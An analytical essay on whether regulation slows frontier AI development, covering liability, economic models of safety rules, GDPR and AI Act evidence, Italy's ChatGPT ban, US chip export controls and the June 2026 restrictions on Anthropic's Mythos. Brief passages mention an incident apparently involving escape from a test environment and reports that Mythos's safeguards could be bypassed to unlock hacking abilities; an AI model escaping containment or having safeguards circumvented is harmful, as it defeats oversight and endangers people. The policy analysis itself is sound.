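Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would cause over $10 trillion in harm, more than five times Anthropic's value. A company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. A lab that expects to go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to keep a disaster's death toll to one million rather than ten million.

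For smaller harms, such as a damaging cyberattack, the threat of a lawsuit is more useful. Amodei wants new safety rules to add to existing liability rather than replace it. A lab that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay even if it had obeyed every regulation. Otherwise, a company could treat the legal minimum as enough.

### Two models of rules that misfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* concerns who has to follow a rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a creator that builds a general-purpose system and an adapter that turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. After the government announces its minimum safety levels, the two companies agree on how to divide the revenue. The creator then invests in safety, and the adapter decides how much more to invest.

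Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of final safety, the two companies divide this equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.5², or 0.75.

If a law requires only the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.9, the creator can add no safety and leave all of it to the adapter. Final safety is then 0.9, lower than without the law, while the creator's profit rises to 0.9. The table's figures are calculated from the model's equations.

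| Minimum safety level | Safety added by creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter: 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Adapter: 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Creator: 1; adapter: 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, a minimum safety level imposed only on the adapter lowers safety if it is set between 0.75 and 1. Below that range, the creator earns more by continuing to invest. Above it, the rule makes the final product safer than it would have been without the rule, but the creator takes nearly all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule can lower safety whenever, without regulation, the creator would have invested something and the adapter would have made a profit.

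Setting a minimum level of safety for both companies can leave both better off, because it commits each of them to investing more. Each would like the other to invest more, but neither will do so on its own because half of the benefit goes to its partner. Laufer and colleagues also simulated one creator and three adapters choosing performance as well as safety. A minimum safety level of 1.2 for the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the creator prevented this and improved safety without reducing performance.

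Customers in this model pay more for a safer product. They may do so for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they are much less likely to pay more for precautions against a rare catastrophe. The model also has only one creator, so it cannot show how a rule affects a race between labs. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with laws that regulate only the use of AI in hospitals or banks, since the lab that trained the AI may then leave more of the safety work to its customers.

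*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, examines when a government should require competitors to be careful. Han later helped run the experiment in which 338 people chose between Safe and Unsafe. In the paper's model, careless companies also move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Companies gradually copy the strategy that earns more.

If the race is short, the prize for winning matters more than what the companies earn along the way. With careless companies moving 1.5 times as fast, as in the experiment, there are three possible outcomes:

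- **Risk below 33 per cent:** Companies choose to be careless, and on average they do better than if all were careful, because the gain in speed is worth more than the occasional disaster. A penalty that forced them to slow down would hold back useful progress.
- **Risk between 33 and 78 per cent:** Companies still choose to be careless, although all would do better if all were careful. A penalty large enough to change their behaviour helps.
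- **Risk above 78 per cent:** Carelessness is so dangerous that companies avoid it without a penalty.

The first boundary comes from comparing two careless companies with two careful ones. The careless pair finish 1.5 times as fast but succeed only if no disaster occurs, so they do better when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1. The second boundary is the risk at which both strategies do equally well against a rival that is as likely to be careful as careless. In longer races, Han and colleagues found some conditions in which companies are too cautious and a government would do better to encourage risk-taking.

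A 33 per cent chance of disaster would be absurd for a government to tolerate in AI. The model sets the boundary that high because it counts only the companies' losses. If outsiders also lose nine times as much as the company in each disaster, the boundary falls to 3.3 per cent. The model is more useful for showing that the right penalty depends on the size of the risk, which regulators know least about.

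### Can regulators enforce rules without good tests?

A rule can require a lab to produce evidence that its model is safe without specifying the test. A fixed test in a statute would suffer from two problems. Existing tests have weaknesses that critics of regulation can point to, and agencies struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a lab.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), companies design their own safety practices under SB 53 and disclose the evidence for them, because they have most of the expertise, while the government checks their claims. A lab can adopt a better test without waiting for a new law. But because each lab chooses its own evidence, regulators lose some of the comparability that a common benchmark would provide.

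The approach depends on officials being able to check the evidence, and California has given them few ways to do so. SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena note that a report on a case like the Hugging Face attack would leave out details such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. They want regulators to have investigative powers and some freedom to change what labs must report.

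Staff and money are easier to supply than a perfect test. New York will charge labs for the cost of its new office, and Illinois will rely on private auditors. There may not be enough auditors at first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection originally planned to delay audits until 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow. AISI's work on Zero Energy suggests that a government body can attract people able to test the strongest models. Limits on computing power would require fewer such people, since auditors would mostly check records of how a lab used its chips.

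A requirement to produce evidence has little force unless someone can reject the evidence. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but California's officials cannot. Under SB 53, a lab can publish alarming test results and start selling the model the same day, as long as its own framework allows the release.

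## Have rules on data and products slowed AI or changed how it is used?

Europe has had general rules that AI companies must obey for longer than the United States has. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, has applied across the EU since May 2018, so researchers have had years to measure its effects. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are much newer. Both laws create regulatory friction, although legislators did not write either to slow a race between frontier labs.

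### How to tell slowing from displacement

A rule slows an activity if less of it happens in total, or if it happens later everywhere. If the activity only moves, the rule has displaced it. The same initial effect can lead to a slowdown or to displacement, depending on how people respond.

| First effect of the rule | Slowing | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| A lab releases a model late in one region | Customers there wait and use less AI | They use a rival's model instead |
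| A product loses a feature | People go without it | They find the feature in another product |
| A company decides not to launch in the region | It never launches | It launches in another country |
| Researchers drop a method | They do less research | They put the same effort into a method that the rule burdens less |
| Users lose access to a service | They stop using AI for the task | They disguise their location or switch to another tool |

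None of these effects slows the race unless the leading labs also take longer to build their next models.

Displacement also distorts the usual way of measuring a law's effects. Most of the studies below use some form of difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the EU after a law and subtracts the change over the same period in a place without the law, usually the United States. This removes worldwide trends, but it assumes that the law had no effect on the comparison country. Suppose a European law prevents 100 start-ups from opening in the EU, and 60 of them open in the United States instead. The world has lost 40 start-ups, but the EU's total has fallen by 160 relative to the US total. If all 100 had moved, the relative fall would be 200, and the world would have lost none. A large gap between the EU and the United States can therefore be a sign of displacement.

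### How often did Europeans get new models late?

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. A short delay and a permanent refusal count equally in these figures.

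Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available. The top-ranked model on Epoch's capability index never reached the UK later than the United States, and it reached the EU later only once. Anthropic opened its web app for Claude 3 Opus to EU users 71 days after US users, though EU developers could build on the model from the first day.

Features that use images, audio or live video were held up more than text features. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Meta's AI assistant and Apple's AI features among the products that had reached Europe late or not at all. Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that this was because the companies had become better at complying and keener to sell everywhere, and regulators had explained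 more clearly how the law applied.

GovAI counted 68 cases of delay or refusal. Its percentages imply about 42 in the EU and 26 in the UK, which add up to the total, so a model held back from both probably counts twice. Regulation appeared to be the main cause in 56 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI calls its attributions tentative because it relied on public sources. Companies may also blame a law they want changed when the real cause is a shortage of chips.

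The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but it was unlikely to find any, because the act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period and the European Commission could not yet enforce them. The data also don't allow a comparison of Europe before and after GDPR, because that law took effect just before the first release in the dataset.

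The EU had a higher rate of delays and refusals than the UK, even though the UK kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, reaches a similar conclusion from the case of Meta, which wanted to train a model on its users' data. British officials soon decided that it could, while Arnal describes national authorities in the EU interpreting the same rules in contradictory ways. Meta had the highest rate of delays and refusals of the four companies, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. All four faced the same laws, so part of the difference between them must come from their own products and choices.

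If slow and inconsistent decisions caused many of the delays, governments could shorten those delays without weakening data protection. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would confirm that a developer may train AI on personal data without each person's consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. CERRE expects this to remove significant legal uncertainty (*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI*, 2026). The European Parliament was still considering the proposal in July (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026).

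### What did GDPR change?

Most research on GDPR concerns ordinary software and business, but it covers more years than any research on AI law. The best-known result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the missing apps would probably have been popular. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, new apps fell by 47 per cent and successful new apps by more than 40 per cent.

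Much of the fall in existing apps probably happened because Google was clearing old and poor-quality apps out of its store at the time (Kollnig and Binns, 2022, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*). The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day at the end of March 2018, about two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store shrank by only about 3 per cent that summer, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016. Google had also changed how it reviewed new apps and how users found them, which could explain part of the fall in new apps. Kollnig and Binns accept that GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they doubt that anyone can measure how many without Google's records.

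In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of the wider research, Martin and von Grafenstein reject the app result for similar reasons. They had expected modest effects at most but concluded that the law has significantly harmed European innovation. Some of the strongest figures they report are on investment. After May 2018, the monthly number of venture-capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to the United States and earlier trends, and the average deal shrank by up to a third. Young companies and those that relied heavily on data suffered most.

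American investors accounted for most of that fall. If they put the money into American companies instead, the comparison counts it twice, as a European loss and an American gain. European venture investment kept growing until 2021, so the studies measure slower growth in those years, and part of the missing growth may have moved abroad.

GDPR also changed what kind of innovation companies pursued. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss a study of German firms in which total innovation did not fall in the first two years. But sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 per cent. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many firms were merely altering existing products to comply with the law, which would count as innovation in the statistics even if customers saw little benefit.

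AI researchers moved slightly towards methods that need less data. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the technology required. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the effects were a 1.6 per cent rise in European companies' patent filings for data-saving methods, such as training on artificial data, a 1.5 per cent fall in filings for data-intensive ones, such as deep learning, and a 1.1 per cent fall in their total AI patenting. Most of this looks like a shift from one kind of research to another, with a small overall loss. The data end in 2021, so the effect may have grown since.

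Companies report much more harm in surveys than these measurements show. Bitkom, a German industry association, has asked companies every year since 2020 whether GDPR had made an innovation project fail or stopped them from attempting one. Between 56 and 100 per cent have said yes. In 2024, 52 per cent said that GDPR obstructed their use of AI. When the research institute ZEW asked German information-economy firms a similar question, 24 per cent said yes. The surveys covered different firms and worded the question differently, but a result that can double depending on the survey is a poor measure of how much AI Europe has lost. But both surveys find that complaints about AI have increased over time.

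Some companies benefited from GDPR. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the law had forced them to organize their data. But most firms have less money and legal expertise. A Scandinavian medical research group reported spending more time on GDPR compliance during a three-year project than on the research.

Companies quickly adapted their online tracking to GDPR. European visitors to news sites received an average of about 87 tracking cookies from outside companies just before the law took effect and 32 just after, but the number then rose to about 58. Anyone who measured only the first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect. Companies recovered much of the lost tracking by asking for consent in ways that nudged users to agree, which Martin and von Grafenstein think goes against the spirit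 of the law.

### Has the AI Act reduced European innovation?

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a paper from the London School of Economics, reach a much more favourable conclusion about European regulation. From 2021 to 2023, the EU spent an average of 2.22 per cent of its national income on research and development, compared with 3.55 per cent in the United States. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimated how much of this gap each of six factors could explain.

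| Factor | Share of the EU-US gap |
|---|---|
| Divided capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Public spending on research | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the factors overlap. The estimate for regulation is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.0 to +9.7 per cent. Even at the top of that range, regulation would explain less than a tenth of the gap.

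We can learn little about AI rules from this result, however, because Tomić and Dragičević measured strictness with an OECD index of product-market regulation, which covers general barriers to competition such as licensing requirements and state control of businesses. A country could pass a very strict AI law without much change in its score. The method may also attribute some effects of regulation to other factors. If GDPR discouraged venture investors, the loss would appear in the table under venture capital, and if national authorities apply a European law in different ways, part of the effect could appear under market integration.

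Tomić and Dragičević also found that AI patent applications from the EU were 98 per cent higher in 2021 than their average for 2016 to 2020, while American ones were 79 per cent higher. The European Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021, so much of the research behind that year's applications must have predated the proposal. The EU also began large subsidy programmes for digital technology around the same time, and the two researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the subsidies' effects from the law's.

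These figures are consistent with the small fall in AI patenting that researchers attribute to GDPR. If GDPR had reduced the 2021 total by 1.1 per cent, growth without it would have been about 100 per cent instead of 98. Rapid growth can easily hide a loss of that size, so a law gains only weak support from the fact that the total number of patents did not fall after it.

Tomić and Dragičević also compared where the inventors of AI patents live with where the owners are based. If European rules drove inventors away, American companies might own many patents by inventors living in Europe. But in every year from 2018 to 2022, more AI patents had American inventors and European owners than the reverse. They treat this as evidence against a brain drain. The test rules out one form of displacement but could easily miss others. A European company that moved its laboratory to California would produce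 the same pattern, and a German researcher who had emigrated there would count as an American inventor.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the AI Act was announced. It found no lasting, statistically significant change over six years, except for a difference between EU and non-EU averages in one source, the OECD. This suggests the announcement did little lasting harm, but companies did not yet have to meet the act's requirements for these devices. Medical devices also have to pass strict safety checks under older laws, so the prospect of more rules may change less in healthcare than in other industries.

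The evidence on start-ups is less favourable to the act. Crunchbase, a company database, lists more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. In that data, the number of new European firms fell significantly relative to the number of American ones after April 2021, whereas the fall after GDPR was slight and temporary. Founders may have expected high compliance costs or disliked the uncertainty. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off an investment boom centred on the United States, which would have widened the gap even without a European law. The comparison also double-counts European founders who opened companies in America, because each one means one fewer European firm and one more American firm.

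The start-up and patent figures point in opposite directions, though both start from the same proposal. Both could be right, since established companies file many patents and new firms often file none. Frey and colleagues found that GDPR strengthened established companies, and the AI Act may have a similar effect. It is equally possible that the act had little effect on either set of figures.

In a survey by The App Association, a trade group for technology start-ups, nearly 60 per cent of small European firms said regulation had delayed their products (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Semafor). So did 44 per cent of small American firms, although the United States has no broad federal AI law. The difference of about 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to the burden of stricter European rules than the 60 per cent. A third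 of the European developers had removed or downgraded features, mostly because of requirements on data handling and safety checks.

The association's president wants the EU to pause, so the group had a reason to publicise these answers. Respondents also had an interest in blaming regulators for late products. And the survey does not show whether removing a feature was useful, as it would be if a safety check made a developer remove one that leaked customers' data.

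### How Italians got around a ban on ChatGPT

Italy is a clearer example of displacement because its rule was sudden and affected a single product. On 1 April 2023 the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. ChatGPT returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

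Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied what Italians did in the first working week of the ban. Many looked for a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's 0-to-100 scale of search popularity, Italian interest in VPNs was about 52 points higher on the first working day than expected from trends in other EU countries, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week.

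The number of Italians using the ordinary entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, hardly changed. But the number using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 per cent. This evidence is indirect, since a search for a VPN does not prove that anyone used one to reach ChatGPT, and few people use Tor. Still, the timing makes evasion the most likely explanation.

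*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version of the research on the ban, covered about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as expected to publish a finished version of their software. Such releases are rare, and the paper found no significant change in the other three measures of activity. The fall in releases is the source of the often-repeated claim that the ban halved the output of Italian programmers.

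Their 2024 paper, which replaced that version, covered more than 36,000 users with broader measures and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems in their software. Many users had little need to evade the ban because they could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

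A ban can be useful even if people evade it. Many employers prohibit VPNs on office computers, and losing an entire country's customers gave OpenAI a strong reason to answer the regulator. Still, the ban probably did little to reduce the use of AI. A longer ban covering every chatbot would have been harder to avoid, but a four-week ban on one product is too little evidence to estimate how much harder.

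### Could these rules slow the frontier?

European rules could slow frontier development by reducing the labs' income, but a late release in one region costs them fairly little. A lab that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU and sells nothing there for 71 days would lose about 5 per cent of a year's revenue (0.25 × 71/365). The real loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the previous model. The lab can also keep training its next model during the delay, so a late European launch does not set back its research, unlike the month's delay in Gan's race model.

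Limits on training data could have a larger effect, because every frontier lab needs data. If regulators had made labs remove all personal information from their training sets, the whole field might have slowed. In practice, the dispute over Meta's training delayed its plans in Europe, and Italy restored ChatGPT within a month of objecting to how OpenAI had trained it. The small shift in European patents from data-intensive to data-saving methods also took place mostly outside frontier labs. None of this is evidence that GDPR delayed the strongest American models.

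A fall in the number of European start-ups would affect the race only if some of the missing firms would have become frontier labs or helped existing ones advance. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models, so losing them would remove useful services and some competition but would not make OpenAI or Anthropic more careful. A start-up that moves to California may find it easier to raise money and join the race.

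Europe's rules have affected customers and smaller companies more visibly than the speed of the leading labs. That doesn't mean regulation can't slow those labs, because neither GDPR nor the Italian ban limited how much computing power a lab could use or how soon it could train its next model. The effects on customers and smaller companies are still a reason to weigh the rules' drawbacks carefully, since delaying a translation feature or a medical project does not make competition among labs safer.

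## Have controls on chips and model releases slowed the developers?

American export controls, unlike Europe's data rules, limit how much computing power some developers can use. In June 2026 the US government also began restricting the release of the strongest American models. Both constraints affect frontier development more directly than anything Europe has tried, but neither applies to all developers. The chip controls target Chinese developers, and the release restrictions applied to particular models from two American labs.

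### What may Nvidia sell to China?

Nvidia, an American company, is the leading supplier of chips for training AI. Its three latest chip generations are Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, from oldest to newest. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it has changed the limits several times.

| Date | Change in the rules | What Chinese firms could legally buy |
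|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans chips that are fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with each other | The H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia built with slower connections |
| October 2023 | The ban extends to the H800 | The H20, a much weaker Hopper chip |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration later declines to enforce | The H20 |
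| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence, and the government lets sales resume that summer | Nothing new, then the H20 again |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the H200, a stronger Hopper chip | The H200 and H20, for vetted firms |
| November 2026 | Five more countries need licences, and data centres abroad must check their customers | The same chips, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them |

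The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that the US puts a 25 per cent tariff on the approved chips and still bars Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason for halting the permitted sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Rubin. Even Chinese firms with a licence had therefore been buying old technology.

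The Trump administration had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed targeted controls on smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia as one option, and the November 2026 rule takes roughly that approach.

### How much computing power have Chinese labs lost?

The effect of the chip controls can't be measured exactly, because there are no public figures for how many chips Chinese labs have now or how many they would have bought without the controls. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips.

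Illegal purchases may have been larger. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports Epoch's estimate that about 2 million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid the final buyer. At the same price, that would be $60 billion of hardware. UA.News took the figure from another outlet, so it deserves caution. If it is roughly right, the controls have denied China much less hardware than the rules alone would imply.

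However, Chinese labs seem to train their models on a much smaller scale than leading developers. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, estimates that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. Leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The comparison is loose because chips differ in speed and labs also need them for experiments and customers.

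### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Suppose the leading labs' computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites. In eight months the leaders would gain a factor of 2.5 from chips and 2 from algorithms, or about 5 in total. A developer with equally good algorithms but a fifth of the computing power would then be roughly eight months behind, and each further halving of its computing power would add about three and a half months.

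On these assumptions, if export controls halved the computing power DeepSeek could use, they delayed it by three or four months. A cut of nine-tenths would have delayed it by 11 months, which is longer than its whole lag behind the leading developer. Unless DeepSeek would have led the world without the controls, either the cut was smaller than nine-tenths or the company made up for part of it with better methods.

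CAISI compared only models that the public could use. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos since February, so the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one was probably more than eight months. The evaluation also came before Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Chinese labs might have trailed even without the controls, so the lag doesn't show that the controls caused it.

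### How Chinese developers adapted

Some developers learned to do more with the chips they could buy. The H800 exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed of the banned H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage that traffic, so that the others could keep calculating while data was in transit. This took about 15 per cent of the cores away from the main work, and the controls still made training slower than it would have been on better chips.

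Other developers obtained better chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who heads Unemployment Labs, found evidence of this in their models' published parameters. Training starts from random numbers, and the order in which a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. Traces of those numbers remain in the finished model. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and chip layout to find those that reproduced these traces.

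The method identifies the chips on which a developer created a model's starting values, and it matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell chips. In a search of that size, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The six matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The matches are strong evidence that the four companies had access to Blackwell chips and somewhat weaker evidence that they did the whole training on them. They do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

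The chips may have been outside China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes Chinese customers renting computing power in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia, as well as smuggling. In one American criminal case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. A few thousand chips are enough for a training run like Kimi K3's and are much easier to smuggle or rent discreetly than the hundred thousand a leading American lab might use. The controls may therefore often fail to stop runs of that smaller size and still prevent the largest ones.

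Access has also been late and uneven. Nvidia began selling Blackwell in quantity around the end of 2024, and the first Chinese models with traces of it came out in April 2026. Any lab would have needed part of those 16 months to install chips and train a model. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. Meituan reported training its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it. The model shows that a Chinese company can train without Nvidia, but gives little evidence of how many alternative chips it could buy or how efficiently it could use them.

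A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to publish their models' parameters. A developer with few chips struggles to serve millions of customers, but users can run a published model on their own chips. Chinese labs have other reasons to publish, such as attracting programmers, so the controls may explain only part of the trend. In November 2025 CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier. If chip controls have encouraged this, they have moved some development toward releases that developers cannot take back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints.

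The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months and changed their methods. When the November rule on remote access appeared, Tencent's president told investors that it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that overseas data centres had mattered, though he also had an interest in discouraging further rules. It is too early to measure that rule's effect. Even if the controls slow DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic still put commercial pressure on each other.

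### What did the US government restrict in June 2026?

The second kind of constraint began when Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. In May President Trump withdrew a draft order on reviewing such models hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American firms, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

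The order created a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws. It also called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The withdrawn draft had allowed 90 days. The order provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, a kind of common threshold that the labs' own frameworks lack. It explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

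Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

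On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that Fable was back worldwide the next day. The public had gone without Fable for 19 days.

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later. OpenAI accepted the process this time but objected to making it permanent.

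The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had treated remote use of software as outside export law since 2009, and that Congress was still considering a bill to change this. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the first letter. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the action or needed to.

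Critics on different sides of politics said the result amounted to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that no lab could regard the framework as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

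### Did the restrictions slow the labs?

The interventions delayed public access by 19 days in one case and 12 in the other. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that they threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The evidence since then gives this forecast little support. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the same month as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. The labs might have moved even faster without the interventions, but a delay of two or three weeks is hard to detect because release schedules change for many other reasons.

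Lost income could slow a lab by leaving it less money for chips. If Anthropic had earned nothing for 19 days, it would have lost about $2.3 billion at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, or 7 per cent of its revenue for those nine months. The real loss was surely much smaller, since customers could keep using its older models.

The order about foreign staff may have done more to slow research than the loss of customers. For two weeks Anthropic could not lawfully let researchers without American nationality or residence use its best existing model, though the letter did not stop it from training a new one. Losing that access could slow research because by the summer AI was already doing a good part of AI research. The order was the only part of the June interventions that directly affected development, and one of the first that the government withdrew.

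Competitors did not have to wait. MiniMax released M3 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both as open-weight models. An American customer who lost access to Fable could turn to another American lab. The talks over GPT-5.6, during which OpenAI changed the model, may have made that release safer without slowing the competition among labs.

The framework's secrecy makes any later effect difficult to measure. If a lab postpones a launch because officials privately ask it to, the public sees only the eventual release date. GovAI studied delays in Europe, but researchers who wanted to do the same for American models would need to know when each model was ready, and only the labs and the government know that.

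### When a model stays inside the company

A 30-day review delays a model's public release by a month, but the lab's researchers can use the model to build the next one during the review. If a lab finishes a better model every two months, roughly the interval between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the review lasts half as long as the lab takes to build the successor.

The June episode followed this pattern in its last days. From 26 June, Anthropic's whole staff could use Mythos again, while the public had neither model. Officials had good reason to put vetted researchers ahead of the public if they mainly feared attacks by outsiders. But that decision would do nothing about dangers that begin inside a lab, such as the Hugging Face attack.

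Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic moved computing power from customers to research during those 19 days. It may have had little to move, because many Fable users probably switched to older Claude models that also needed chips. A longer ban would free more computing power. The amount also depends on how much of a lab's computing power serves its newest model and whether customers accept a substitute.

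Little is publicly known about how far internal models are ahead of released ones. The best-documented case is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for about four months. A few dozen trusted organisations had access from April, and the public version, released in June, had stronger safeguards. Anthropic chose to delay the release before the government stepped in. By November it again had an internal model newer than the one it was selling, but it is uncertain how much stronger that model was.

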